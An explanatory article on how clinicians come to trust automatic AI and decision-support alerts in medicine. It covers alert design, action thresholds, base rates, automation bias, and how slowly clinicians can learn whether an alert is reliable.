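# How clinicians come to trust AI recommendations they did not ask for

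## What automatic recommendations are and what it means to trust them well

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians, the people who make decisions about a patient's care. Clinicians include physicians, nurses and, in many countries, clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without having trained as physicians. Some of this software gives advice only when a clinician asks for it. Some runs in the background of the electronic medical record and displays a warning or suggestion when an event in the record triggers it. An automatic recommendation is advice that appears this way, without the clinician asking for it.

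A family doctor sees a woman with a cough and a sharp pain on one side of her chest, enters "chest infection" as the diagnosis and saves the note. A box then appears on the screen, listing a knee replacement three weeks ago and a resting pulse of 112, and suggesting a test for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor has a full waiting room and thought the matter was settled. The suggestion may well be right, but it may also be the fourth of the morning, after three that were wrong. Whether the doctor should act on it is a separate question from whether doctors in that position do act on the right suggestions and dismiss the wrong ones.

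Warnings of this kind have existed for decades, and most have run on fixed rules. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), a paper on training language models for clinical work, describes a shift from tools that answer queries or apply such rules towards assistants that suggest next steps unprompted. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a language model built into the patient record in 16 Kenyan clinics. Such a model can comment on what the clinician has written.

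### From an event in the record to a box on the screen

*CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from the health data standards body HL7, defines how record systems connect to advice software. An event in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order, prompts the record system to send the software a message that identifies the patient, often with the data the software needs, such as recent test results. The software applies its rules or runs its model, and should reply within about half a second. It returns a set of "cards", each with a one-sentence summary, a level of urgency (info, warning or critical) and perhaps a button that carries out the suggestion. If it has no advice to give, it returns an empty list. The record system controls how the cards are displayed.

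Somebody has usually decided in advance how high a risk must be before a card appears. For example, a model might put a patient's chance of a clot at 7%, and the card appears only if that is above the chosen threshold. A fixed rule such as "pulse above 100" also sets a threshold, but more crudely.

Sensitivity is the share of real problems for which the system raises an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The base rate is how common the problem is among the patients the system watches. A designer who lowers the alert threshold will catch more clots but also send more alerts about patients who have none. When a problem is rare, nearly every patient is free of it, so even a low rate of false alerts among those patients can produce more false alerts than there are real cases. The same software's alerts can therefore be mostly right on a ward full of very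 sick people and mostly wrong in a general clinic. How often alerts must be correct to be worth acting on depends on how much harm false alerts and missed problems do.

A hospital can learn a good deal about this before any clinician sees a recommendation by running the system on live records with its output hidden, a practice called silent running. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. One of the physicians who help design the hospital's alerts described collecting data silently for a few weeks, sometimes a month, before launch.

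Automatic recommendations appear in several forms. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing work. A passive flag is a notice that requires no response, such as a coloured line beside an abnormal value. A ranked list orders possible diagnoses or treatments by likelihood. On a scan, the recommendation may be a mark around a suspicious spot. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that makes these marks as a "second reader" that can spot lesions the radiologist might miss and whose findings the radiologist accepts or dismisses.

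The same recommendation can be delivered in different forms. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) presented advice to prescribe a particular class of heart failure drug both as a pop-up at the moment of ordering and as a sidebar entry. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a project at the University of California, San Francisco, where the team chose a coloured notice at the side of the anaesthetist's screen because they feared that a pop-up might fire during an emergency in the operating room. Over time, interruption also leads to alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention as the alerts become more numerous, repetitive or inaccurate.

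### Asking and being told

Requested advice appears only after the clinician presses a button or types a question. For example, a hospital doctor might describe a puzzling patient to a language model. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* cites a 2024 survey in which 12% of physicians reported using AI as a diagnostic tool. Asking shows that the doctor has a doubt and is willing to spend a minute on it.

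The weakness of advice on request is that doctors must first notice their own doubt. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) points out that physicians do not necessarily know when advice would help. It cites a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program that doctors had to open themselves, in which junior doctors in children's clinics sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time. A family doctor who is mistakenly sure of a chest infection will not ask for advice. This is a good argument for automatic advice, and the main one.

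The drawback is that the advice now reaches clinicians who are confident, busy, or already decided. One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that, when moving fast through patients and orders, "you might click through it because you're not paying as much attention."

Whether the doctor has already reached a diagnosis also seems to matter. In their own experiment, Kostopoulou and colleagues had 297 British general practitioners diagnose nine simulated patients each. A control group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient anything. The third group saw a list only after entering a diagnosis, and it left out whatever their questions had already ruled out. Neither group had asked for its list. The unaided doctors were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69% and those with the late list in 65%. Only the early list reliably improved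 accuracy over no list, which is relevant to the opening example because the box there appears late. However, the data do not exclude a small benefit from the late list, and the early list was presented in a way that would hardly be acceptable in a working clinic. It stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds, and the doctors had to confirm that they had read it.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* gives little support to the idea that early suggestions work by making doctors less sure of themselves. In one of its experiments, with 248 family physicians, average certainty about the initial diagnosis was the same with suggestions as without, and the physicians later changed that diagnosis in 15% of cases with suggestions and 19% without. Doctors who ask for advice are already open to it, and unrequested advice does not seem to create that openness. A high acceptance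 rate among doctors who requested advice is therefore weak evidence of how doctors will respond when the same advice starts to appear automatically.

### Belief, behaviour and four outcomes

Trust here means a clinician's belief that the system's advice is good enough to act on, which is separate from what the clinician then does. The distinction comes from research on automation outside medicine, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Experience and information shape beliefs about the machine, those beliefs produce the attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention may or may not become behaviour. Other factors intervene along the way, so an operator can trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time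 to engage it. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't believe an alert can still accept it because that is the quickest way to clear the screen.

Lee and See argue that trust should match what the machine can do, rather than simply be high, so that people use it where it works and override it where it fails. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost benefits they could have had. In medicine, over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency towards over-reliance.

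A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. The invented figures below show two clinicians who each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right.

| Outcome | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 78 | 64 |
| Right advice, rejected (under-reliance) | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (over-reliance) | 2 | 16 |
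| Wrong advice, rejected | 18 | 4 |
| Share of all advice accepted | 80% | 80% |

A and B both accept 80% of the recommendations they see, but A responds correctly to 96 out of 100 and B to only 68. B is just as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, B would do better to accept everything, which would give 80 correct responses.

B may still believe, correctly, that the system is right four times in five. Lee and See define three terms that help describe what B's trust lacks. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes greater capability from less. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. A doctor with specific trust would know, for example, that the clot warning works well after surgery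 and badly in pregnancy. Trust that is calibrated in the full sense matches how often the system is right in the situation at hand, which requires all three properties and not just knowledge of the system's average accuracy.

Real versions of the table are rare because somebody has to review the records and decide which alerts were right. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* for 382 passive drug warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse found only 28 of the warnings appropriate to the patient. Physicians followed 13 of those and overrode 15. They properly overrode 340 inappropriate warnings and responded wrongly to 8, and the reviewers could not judge the remaining 6 responses. The reviewers judged 92% of the physicians' responses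 appropriate, even though physicians overrode 93% of the warnings, a rate that could look like a breakdown of trust.

The second figure overstates how well the physicians judged the warnings. Nearly all the warnings were wrong, so someone who overrode every one unread would have scored about the same. The 15 missed out of 28 is more informative, but the sample is small. The reviewers' agreement about the physicians' responses was also only fair, and Park and colleagues deliberately picked 20 warnings that physicians often override, so the proportions do not describe drug alerts in general.

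Their study also shows that automatic logs can miss overrides. The hospital's log had recorded 182 of the 382 warnings as not overridden. The reviewers counted an override whenever the physician re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours, and by that definition at least 155 of those 182 warnings were overridden.

Hospitals usually have only the log. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, suggests acceptance over time as a way to evaluate alerts. A member of the information systems staff told Khan and Schnipper that an alert with even 20% acceptance is "a really good" one. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* coded each response to an alert as one if the clinician took a meaningful action, such as placing an order, and as zero otherwise. Under the HL7 standard, the feedback sent to the advice software is either "accepted" or "overridden",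 and a card that the clinician ignores generates no report. These measures of behaviour can show that clinicians have stopped responding to an alert, but they cannot distinguish clinician A from clinician B.

### Trusting the silence

Every outcome in the table begins with an alert, but most patients don't trigger one. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which analyzes warning systems in general, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is not taking precautions as long as no warning comes. (Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation, and Browne and colleagues use it for asking a system for its recommendation.) The family doctor complies by ordering the test for a clot when the alert appears, and relies, in Meyer's sense, by no longer thinking about clots when no alert appears.

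Complying with alerts makes sense when they are usually correct, so it depends on positive predictive value. Feeling safe when there is no alert makes sense when few patients without an alert turn out to have the problem, which depends on sensitivity and the base rate. Doctors can't easily learn from experience whether that feeling is justified. If clots are rare, nearly every patient without an alert will have no clot, even when the software misses half of the clots. Doctors also see false alerts on the screen, whereas a missed clot shows up later, perhaps in another hospital.

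Under HL7's standard, software with nothing to recommend returns an empty list, and the screen stays blank. The screen may also stay blank because the software never ran.

*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) applied Meyer's distinction to a large reminder system for preventing further heart disease in patients who already had it. Physicians acted on the reminders (compliance), but there was no sign that they took the absence of a reminder to mean that nothing needed doing (reliance). This is reassuring, but the reminders concerned long-term care such as cholesterol control, where physicians have other prompts and plenty of time. It is less clear whether the finding applies to a system that monitors for sudden deterioration.

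Researchers also dispute whether the two responses reflect two kinds of trust or only two kinds of behaviour. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* found, as Meyer's distinction would suggest, that false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, while misses affected reliance but not compliance. But trust explained only the effect of false alarms. The evidence favoured misses changing reliance by some route other than trust, and the study concludes that the distinction does not mark two types of trust. If that holds for clinicians, a questionnaire about trust could detect the damage done by false alerts but not a change in how closely doctors watch patients who have triggered no alert.

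## How accurate an alert must be before a clinician should act on it

Accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one seldom do equal harm. A clinician can therefore be right to act on an alert that is probably false, if missing a real problem would be sufficiently worse than responding to a false alarm.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert is correct. Compared with not acting, acting on a correct alert brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm H. A clinician who always acts on such alerts gains an average of p × B − (1 − p) × H per alert, which is positive when p is greater than H / (B + H). If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%, so the clinician should act on some alerts that are probably false. If B and H are equal, the threshold is 50%.

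The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this model to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis remains uncertain and for whom no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the benefit of treatment minus its harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving blood thinners to 100 people with a clot in the lung prevents 20 severe complications and causes 2 equally severe bleeds. B is then 18. Treating 100 people without a clot only causes the 2 bleeds, so C is 2 and the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a complication of the clot, B falls to 16, C rises to 4 and the threshold becomes 20%. Two patients with the same alert and the same probability of a clot can therefore reasonably make different choices.

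How probable a disease must be before clinicians treat it varies widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly. Clinicians want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung.

One can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. This is useful because few clinicians could state B and C outright. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* did not agree on how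 probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must be before they would act. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that calculated thresholds often look implausible beside those that doctors use in practice. They suspect that analysts sometimes apply the model where it does not fit, and that the model often leaves out what patients value.

### How much the base rate matters

The comparison also requires p, which depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows the alerts from a system that flags 80% of patients who have the problem (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). It covers 1,000 patients on an ordinary ward and 1,000 on a high-risk ward.

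| | Ordinary ward (base rate 2%) | High-risk ward (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the problem | 20 | 200 |
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| Patients without the problem | 980 | 800 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 67% |

Alerts on both wards clear a threshold of 10%. If the threshold is 50%, only those on the high-risk ward do.

The base rate of 2% is realistic. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) uses it for the share of patients on general wards who deteriorate on a given day. At that rate, a score with 99% sensitivity loses half its positive predictive value, from about two-thirds to one-third, when its specificity drops from 99% to 96%. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found a similar gap in real alerts, with specificities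 of 78% to 99% but positive predictive values of only 5.8% to 54%. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) repeats radiologists' term for this experience, the "accuracy paradox", in which a system with good test results seems inaccurate to its users because most of its alerts are false.

Developers often report the C-statistic, the chance that a system scores a random patient with the problem higher than a random patient without it. It doesn't account for the base rate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative scores. One has a C-statistic of 0.93 and, at its chosen cut-off, catches 85% of deteriorations, with 11% of its alerts correct. The other has a C-statistic of 0.88 and catches 70%, but 30% of its alerts are correct.

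Which score is better depends on the action threshold. Decision curve analysis compares them by net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus the product of C/B and the number of false alerts. For every 100 patients watched for a day, the score with the higher C-statistic produces 1.7 true alerts and about 14 false ones, while the other produces 1.4 and about 3. At a threshold of 10%, where C/B is one-ninth, their net benefits are about 0.2 and 1.0, so the score with the lower C-statistic is much better. The order reverses only when the threshold falls below about 3%, which means that catching one deterioration is worth answering about 35 false alerts.

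Some hospitals let the people who will receive the alerts choose the cut-off for triggering them. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows the clinical team the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several cut-offs before the team chooses one.

Positive predictive value is an average over all of a system's alerts. A patient whose score barely passed the cut-off is less likely to have the problem than that average, and a patient with a very high score is more likely to have it. The clinician may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the patient has just run up the stairs. On the ordinary ward, the clinician's estimate of p should start at 14%, but a minute with the patient can change it a lot.

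### Looking at the patient and accepting the advice

Most automatic recommendations present a problem for the clinician to consider and suggest a test or treatment for it. Considering the problem is much less burdensome than testing or treating the patient. If finding a missed clot is worth a hundred times as much as the few minutes a second look takes, the look is justified whenever the probability of a missed clot is above about 1%.

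Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises, sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the test threshold the doctor does nothing, above the higher treatment threshold the doctor treats without testing, and between them the doctor investigates. For the family doctor to follow the advice in the clot warning, the probability of a clot needs to exceed only the test threshold, and the doctor can ask about the knee operation and examine the leg before deciding whether it does.

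Much disagreement about whether an alert is good enough comes from confusing these thresholds. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* calls its own model's positive predictive values, which reached 21% at best, "worthless". Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a value below 50%, generally unacceptable in a diagnostic test, may be tolerable in an early warning of something deadly, because a brief assessment is enough to confirm or dismiss the warning. At 20%, staff assess five patients for each real case. That makes 21% rather good for an alert that only prompts a bedside assessment, though "worthless" may be fair if the alert is supposed to start treatment by itself.

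In a study by Gomes and colleagues, screening children for sepsis was much more accurate when it included a clinician's assessment. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review, reports that electronic screening alone had a positive predictive value of 2.94%, or about one correct alert in 34. With a clinician's assessment, the value rose to 42.0% and sensitivity rose slightly, from 86.7% to 90.0%. Few people would treat a child based on the electronic alert alone, but it was a reasonable way to choose which children to examine.

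Designers can build the distinction into the software. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system with two levels of message. A "warning" prompts clinicians to monitor the patient closely for a few hours and perhaps investigate, while an "alert" indicates a high probability of sepsis and prompts them to treat.

Checking an alert is a small burden only if alerts are infrequent. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes an imaginary intensive care unit with 20 beds, where software recalculates each patient's score six times a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year, and at a positive predictive value of 20% roughly five of the six need no action. The threshold formula treats each alert separately, but a false alert also leaves staff with less attention for the next one. An accurate value of C includes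 that loss, so C grows with the number of alerts.

### What the alert adds

B measures how much difference acting on the alert makes, not how serious the illness is. If the doctor has already ordered the scan and started the blood thinner, a correct warning about a clot changes nothing. B is then zero, the threshold C / (0 + C) is 100%, and the alert isn't worth the interruption however accurate it is.

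Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, collected user feedback on live alerts in Germany. At one hospital, users left 134 responses as they closed alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They judged 27.6% of the alerts false, already knew of the risk in 38.1% of cases, and found the remaining 34.3% useful. An evaluation that counted only false alerts would have put the useful share at 72.4%, about twice what users reported.

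The first two figures both have limitations. Some users closed the alert long after it appeared and may have learned of the risk in the meantime. Of the 20 patients with supposedly false alerts who had already gone home, 4 left with a recorded diagnosis of acute kidney injury.

The clinicians who spoke to Khan and Schnipper also rarely found that sepsis alerts told them anything new, and several of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues said that their software mainly found obvious bleeds. A developer can miss this problem by testing a model on data recorded after doctors already suspected the condition, as *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model.

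However, clinicians may know about a problem without having dealt with it. A doctor may know that a patient's kidneys are failing, for example, and still forget to stop a drug that damages them. The alert should therefore be compared with the care the patient would have received without it. A hospital can estimate this roughly by running the alerts silently and checking whether clinicians had already ordered the right test or treatment when each hidden alert would have appeared.

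### Correct advice that is still inappropriate

Khan and Schnipper's clinicians also described alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient. Such alerts can fail in several ways, each of which changes p, B or C.

The benefit of acting on an alert depends partly on when it arrives. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicted the formal onset three hours ahead would therefore alert them four hours after that time. However, the clinicians were reading prepared cases, all of which involved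 sepsis, and might have been slower on a busy ward.

An alert can also come at the wrong point in the work. A physician who helps design alerts at Khan and Schnipper's hospital gave the example of a warning about a critical test result from five days earlier that appears just as the doctor is about to order the patient's discharge. Some of the radiologists said the software's marks reached them too late to help.

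Whether a clinician should act on an alert also depends on local policy and equipment. When Khan and Schnipper's hospital updated its policy on contrast dye for scans, checking the alerts against the new policy took months. During such a period, an alert can work as programmed but recommend something the hospital no longer wants. Advice to scan the lungs doesn't help if the clinic has no scanner and can't send the patient to one.

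p depends partly on how closely the patient resembles those the system was built on. Sun and colleagues tested models on records from live use at each of their three hospitals, using models trained at the other two. The average C-statistic fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, and that of a kidney injury model fell by 20.5 percentage points in one of these transfers. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites an algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public screening in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity as low as 14%, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures.

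A patient can be unusual even in the hospital where the model was trained. Khan and Schnipper mention people with severe heart failure whose blood pressure may always be around 90/50, which is low enough to suggest sepsis in someone else. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that reviewers accept overrides of drug warnings when, for example, the patient has already tolerated the drug.

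### How unreliable an aid can be before it does harm

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to measure the level of reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without one. The best-known estimate is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon estimated how accurate an aid must be to improve performance. They used 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. The participants could see all the raw data and knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons from −2 to 2, according to whether the aid had made performance significantly worse or better, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy.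 The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies and a better measure, the size of each effect. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not have crossed zero, so the 65% figure is a weak basis for a general rule.

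The 70% refers to reliability, which in these analyses is the share of all occasions on which the aid is right, including those on which it correctly raises no alert. It is therefore not a minimum for positive predictive value. The system in the table is 90% reliable on the ordinary ward, where 14% of its alerts are correct, and 88% reliable on the high-risk ward, where 67% are correct. Software that never raised an alert would be 98% reliable on the ordinary ward.

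Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing software that warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The software's accuracy was well above 65% if they counted every time it was correctly silent, and far below 65% if they counted none of those times. They concluded that a response should raise an accuracy score only as far as it gives the controller useful information. They also looked for a cut-off in positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, but could not find one. In one of their 12 studies, students searching a display did better with an aid even though only 23% of its alerts were correct.

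Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people used an aid for one task while doing another by hand. The more often alerts were correct, the more often participants followed them without checking. Once about 70% of alerts were correct, participants followed them blindly more often than they checked. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's figure and suggests that people check about as much as they should. The match may be a coincidence, since Schuler's figure covers only alerts while Wickens and Dixon's covers everything the aid does, and only three articles supplied the data on checking alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* warns that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it.

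In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler describes, most participants followed every alert or none when they had no way to check them, and fewer did so when they could check. For someone who has only the alert to go on, this is the right strategy under the threshold formula, because if p is above the threshold every time, they should act every time. Probability matching, such as accepting 80% of alerts because 80% are correct, gives worse results, as it would for clinician B in the earlier table. Checking the alerts makes it possible to do better than with either strategy.

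### False alarms, misses and the move from laboratory to ward

False alarms and misses can damage trust to different degrees. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, also described by Schuler, participants followed alerts blindly about 25% less often when the share of correct alerts fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on the absence of an alert fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%, so a small increase in misses reduced reliance as much as a large increase in false alarms. Across all 22 studies, however, Schuler found no significant difference between the two effects, and experiments on whether false alarms make people ignore later alerts have given inconsistent results.

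On a ward, false alarms probably damage trust more than misses do, because doctors, unlike the participants in many of these experiments, rarely learn of a miss right away.

Other differences make it unwise to apply the laboratory figures to medical alerts. Many of the participants were students, their mistakes harmed no patient, and the problems they looked for were often far more common than 2%. Wickens and Dixon left out any study in which the aid had information that the user could not see, but a medical alert may use a test result that the doctor has not had time to open. Such an alert could be useful at a lower reliability than the laboratory figures suggest.

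In the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, people did worse with the aid only on tasks they were doing alongside a more important one. This seems relevant to medicine, because a family doctor with a full waiting room is in much the same position when an alert appears.

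## How much experience it takes to learn whether an alert is reliable

A doctor can use the threshold formula only if they know p, the probability that an alert is correct. Without a published figure, a family doctor has to estimate p from the alerts they see. The doctor already has some opinion of the system before the first alert. *Acceptance, initial trust formation, and human biases in artificial intelligence* describes initial trust in an unfamiliar system as a product of assumptions and quick inferences from limited information. Each alert then gives the doctor a reason to revise that opinion.

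### A running count of right and wrong alerts

Statisticians often represent such an estimate with the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of p is. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. Each correct alert adds 1 to a, each false alert adds 1 to b, and the current estimate of p is a / (a + b). A doctor who considers every value of p equally plausible starts with a and b both at 1, which gives an estimate of 50%.

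Suppose the family doctor has seen only three alerts, all false, before the clot warning appears. With a and b both starting at 1, the three false alerts raise b to 4, so the estimated chance that an alert is correct is 1/5, or 20%. If the test then finds a clot, a rises to 2 and the estimate to 2/6, or 33%. The doctor still knows very little about how reliable the alerts are, because the central 95% of the curve runs from 5% to 72%.

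A colleague who already had good reason to trust the software might start at 8 and 2, as if eight of ten earlier alerts had been correct. After the same four alerts, that colleague's estimate falls from 80% to 9/14, or 64%. Both doctors have updated correctly, and their estimates will converge if they keep seeing the same alerts.

When a clinician's estimate of an alert's reliability is high, a false alert lowers it by more than a correct one raises it. After 8 correct alerts and 2 false ones, another correct alert raises the estimate by about 2 percentage points, while a false one lowers it by about 7. It can therefore be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it. Each new alert also changes the estimate less as the total grows. After 80 correct alerts and 20 false ones, another false alert lowers the estimate by less than 1 point.

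### How many alerts it takes

The usual formula for estimating a proportion to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d². If half of the alerts are correct and the doctor wants to know this to within 10 percentage points, n is 96. At one alert a week, that takes nearly two years. A margin of 5 points takes 384 alerts, or more than seven years. (The alert counts here are original calculations from textbook formulas, not findings about clinicians.)

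A doctor may only need to tell a poor tool from a good one, which is easier. About 20 alerts are enough to distinguish a tool that is right half the time from one that is right 80% of the time. A doctor who judges the tool to be good when at least 14 of the 20 alerts are correct has about a 6% chance of being wrong if the tool is poor and a 9% chance if it is good. At one alert a week, 20 alerts take between four and five months.

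Smaller differences take much longer to detect. On the ordinary ward in the earlier table, 14% of alerts were correct, just above an action threshold of 10%. Estimating p to within those 4 percentage points takes about 290 alerts. A mistake does little harm when p is that close to the threshold, because acting and not acting have nearly the same average result.

Someone who sees five alerts a day sees 96 in about four working weeks, but alert fatigue becomes a danger at that rate. The rarest warnings are the hardest to learn about. If the tool works better for some patients than for others, a doctor who wants separate estimates for surgical and pregnant patients needs enough alerts for each group.

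Chance also leads colleagues to different early opinions of the same tool. If the tool is right half the time, one doctor in eight will find that the first three alerts are all wrong, and another one in eight will find that they are all correct. In a department of 40, that makes about five sceptics and five enthusiasts, all honestly reporting what they saw.

### Why clinicians learn more slowly than this

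These figures assume that the doctor promptly learns whether each alert was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that such feedback may be the exception with AI advice. It can arrive late, reflect other causes as well as the advice, or never arrive. A scan may show the same day whether a patient has a clot, but a warning that a patient's kidneys will fail within a year can take the whole year to check.

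Experiments show that feedback helps people learn whether advice is reliable. In one, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then received a language model's advice on five of them. The advice on the first four was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and confidently, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the model and saw the correct answer each time, 67% gave in if its earlier advice had been right and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

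Other students saw only a one-line answer from the model, which is closer to an alert. Fewer followed it (25% and 6% with feedback, 19% and 16% without), but the pattern was similar. Doctors know more about their patients than these students knew about physics and probability, so they would probably catch more errors without feedback. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations without explicit feedback, also found no overall learning with repetition.

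Clinicians who ignore an alert often never find out whether it was right. If the family doctor follows up one alert in five, learning whether 96 alerts were right takes 480 alerts, or about nine years at one a week. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), a theoretical analysis, assumes that people learn the true outcome whatever they decide. It says that learning to use AI advice efficiently is significantly harder when feedback is partial, and leaves that case to future work.

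Ignoring alerts also makes low trust hard to correct. A doctor who gives up after three false alerts and dismisses the rest unread may never find out that the three were bad luck, whereas one who trusts the software too much keeps ordering tests and sees many of them come back negative.

The alerts a doctor does follow up are seldom a representative sample either. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 clot warnings are correct. The doctor tests the 20 patients who look most unwell and finds 12 clots. The other 8 clots are among the 80 patients who weren't tested. The doctor therefore sees the warning proved right 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Following up more alerts in the same way makes the doctor more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

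Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct. A patient who gets antibiotics after a sepsis alert and recovers may have had early sepsis or may not have needed antibiotics. Doctors who credit the software with every confirmed case can also overrate it, because its alerts may partly reflect their own suspicions and the care already under way. Mirugwe reports that the Epic Sepsis Model identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when the analysis used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

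Misses are the hardest to learn about. On the ordinary ward, about 1 in 220 patients without an alert has the problem if sensitivity is 80%, and about 1 in 90 if it is 50%. Distinguishing these two sensitivities as reliably as in the 20-alert example would take about 1,400 patients without an alert, and somebody would have to find out what happened to each one.

Finally, the software may change. A doctor who sees one alert a week and gets a new version every six months has 26 alerts per version, enough to estimate a 50% positive predictive value only to within about 19 points. Experience with the old version is still useful if the update was small. A simple way to give it less weight is to shrink the counts of correct and false alerts, for example from 50 and 50 to 25 and 25, which keeps the estimate the same but lets new alerts change it more. How far to shrink the counts depends on what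 changed in the software, which clinicians may not know.

### How people actually revise their trust

With instant feedback, people can learn fairly quickly when a machine is right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants, not clinicians, judged whether each of 50 answers from an AI was correct. The AI was right half the time, and in the standard version its confidence was higher when it was right. Participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten judgements to 86% in the last ten, where the highest possible accuracy was 97%. The median session took about nine minutes. When high confidence instead meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A clinician who sees one alert a week would take almost a year to see 50, and would get far worse feedback on them.

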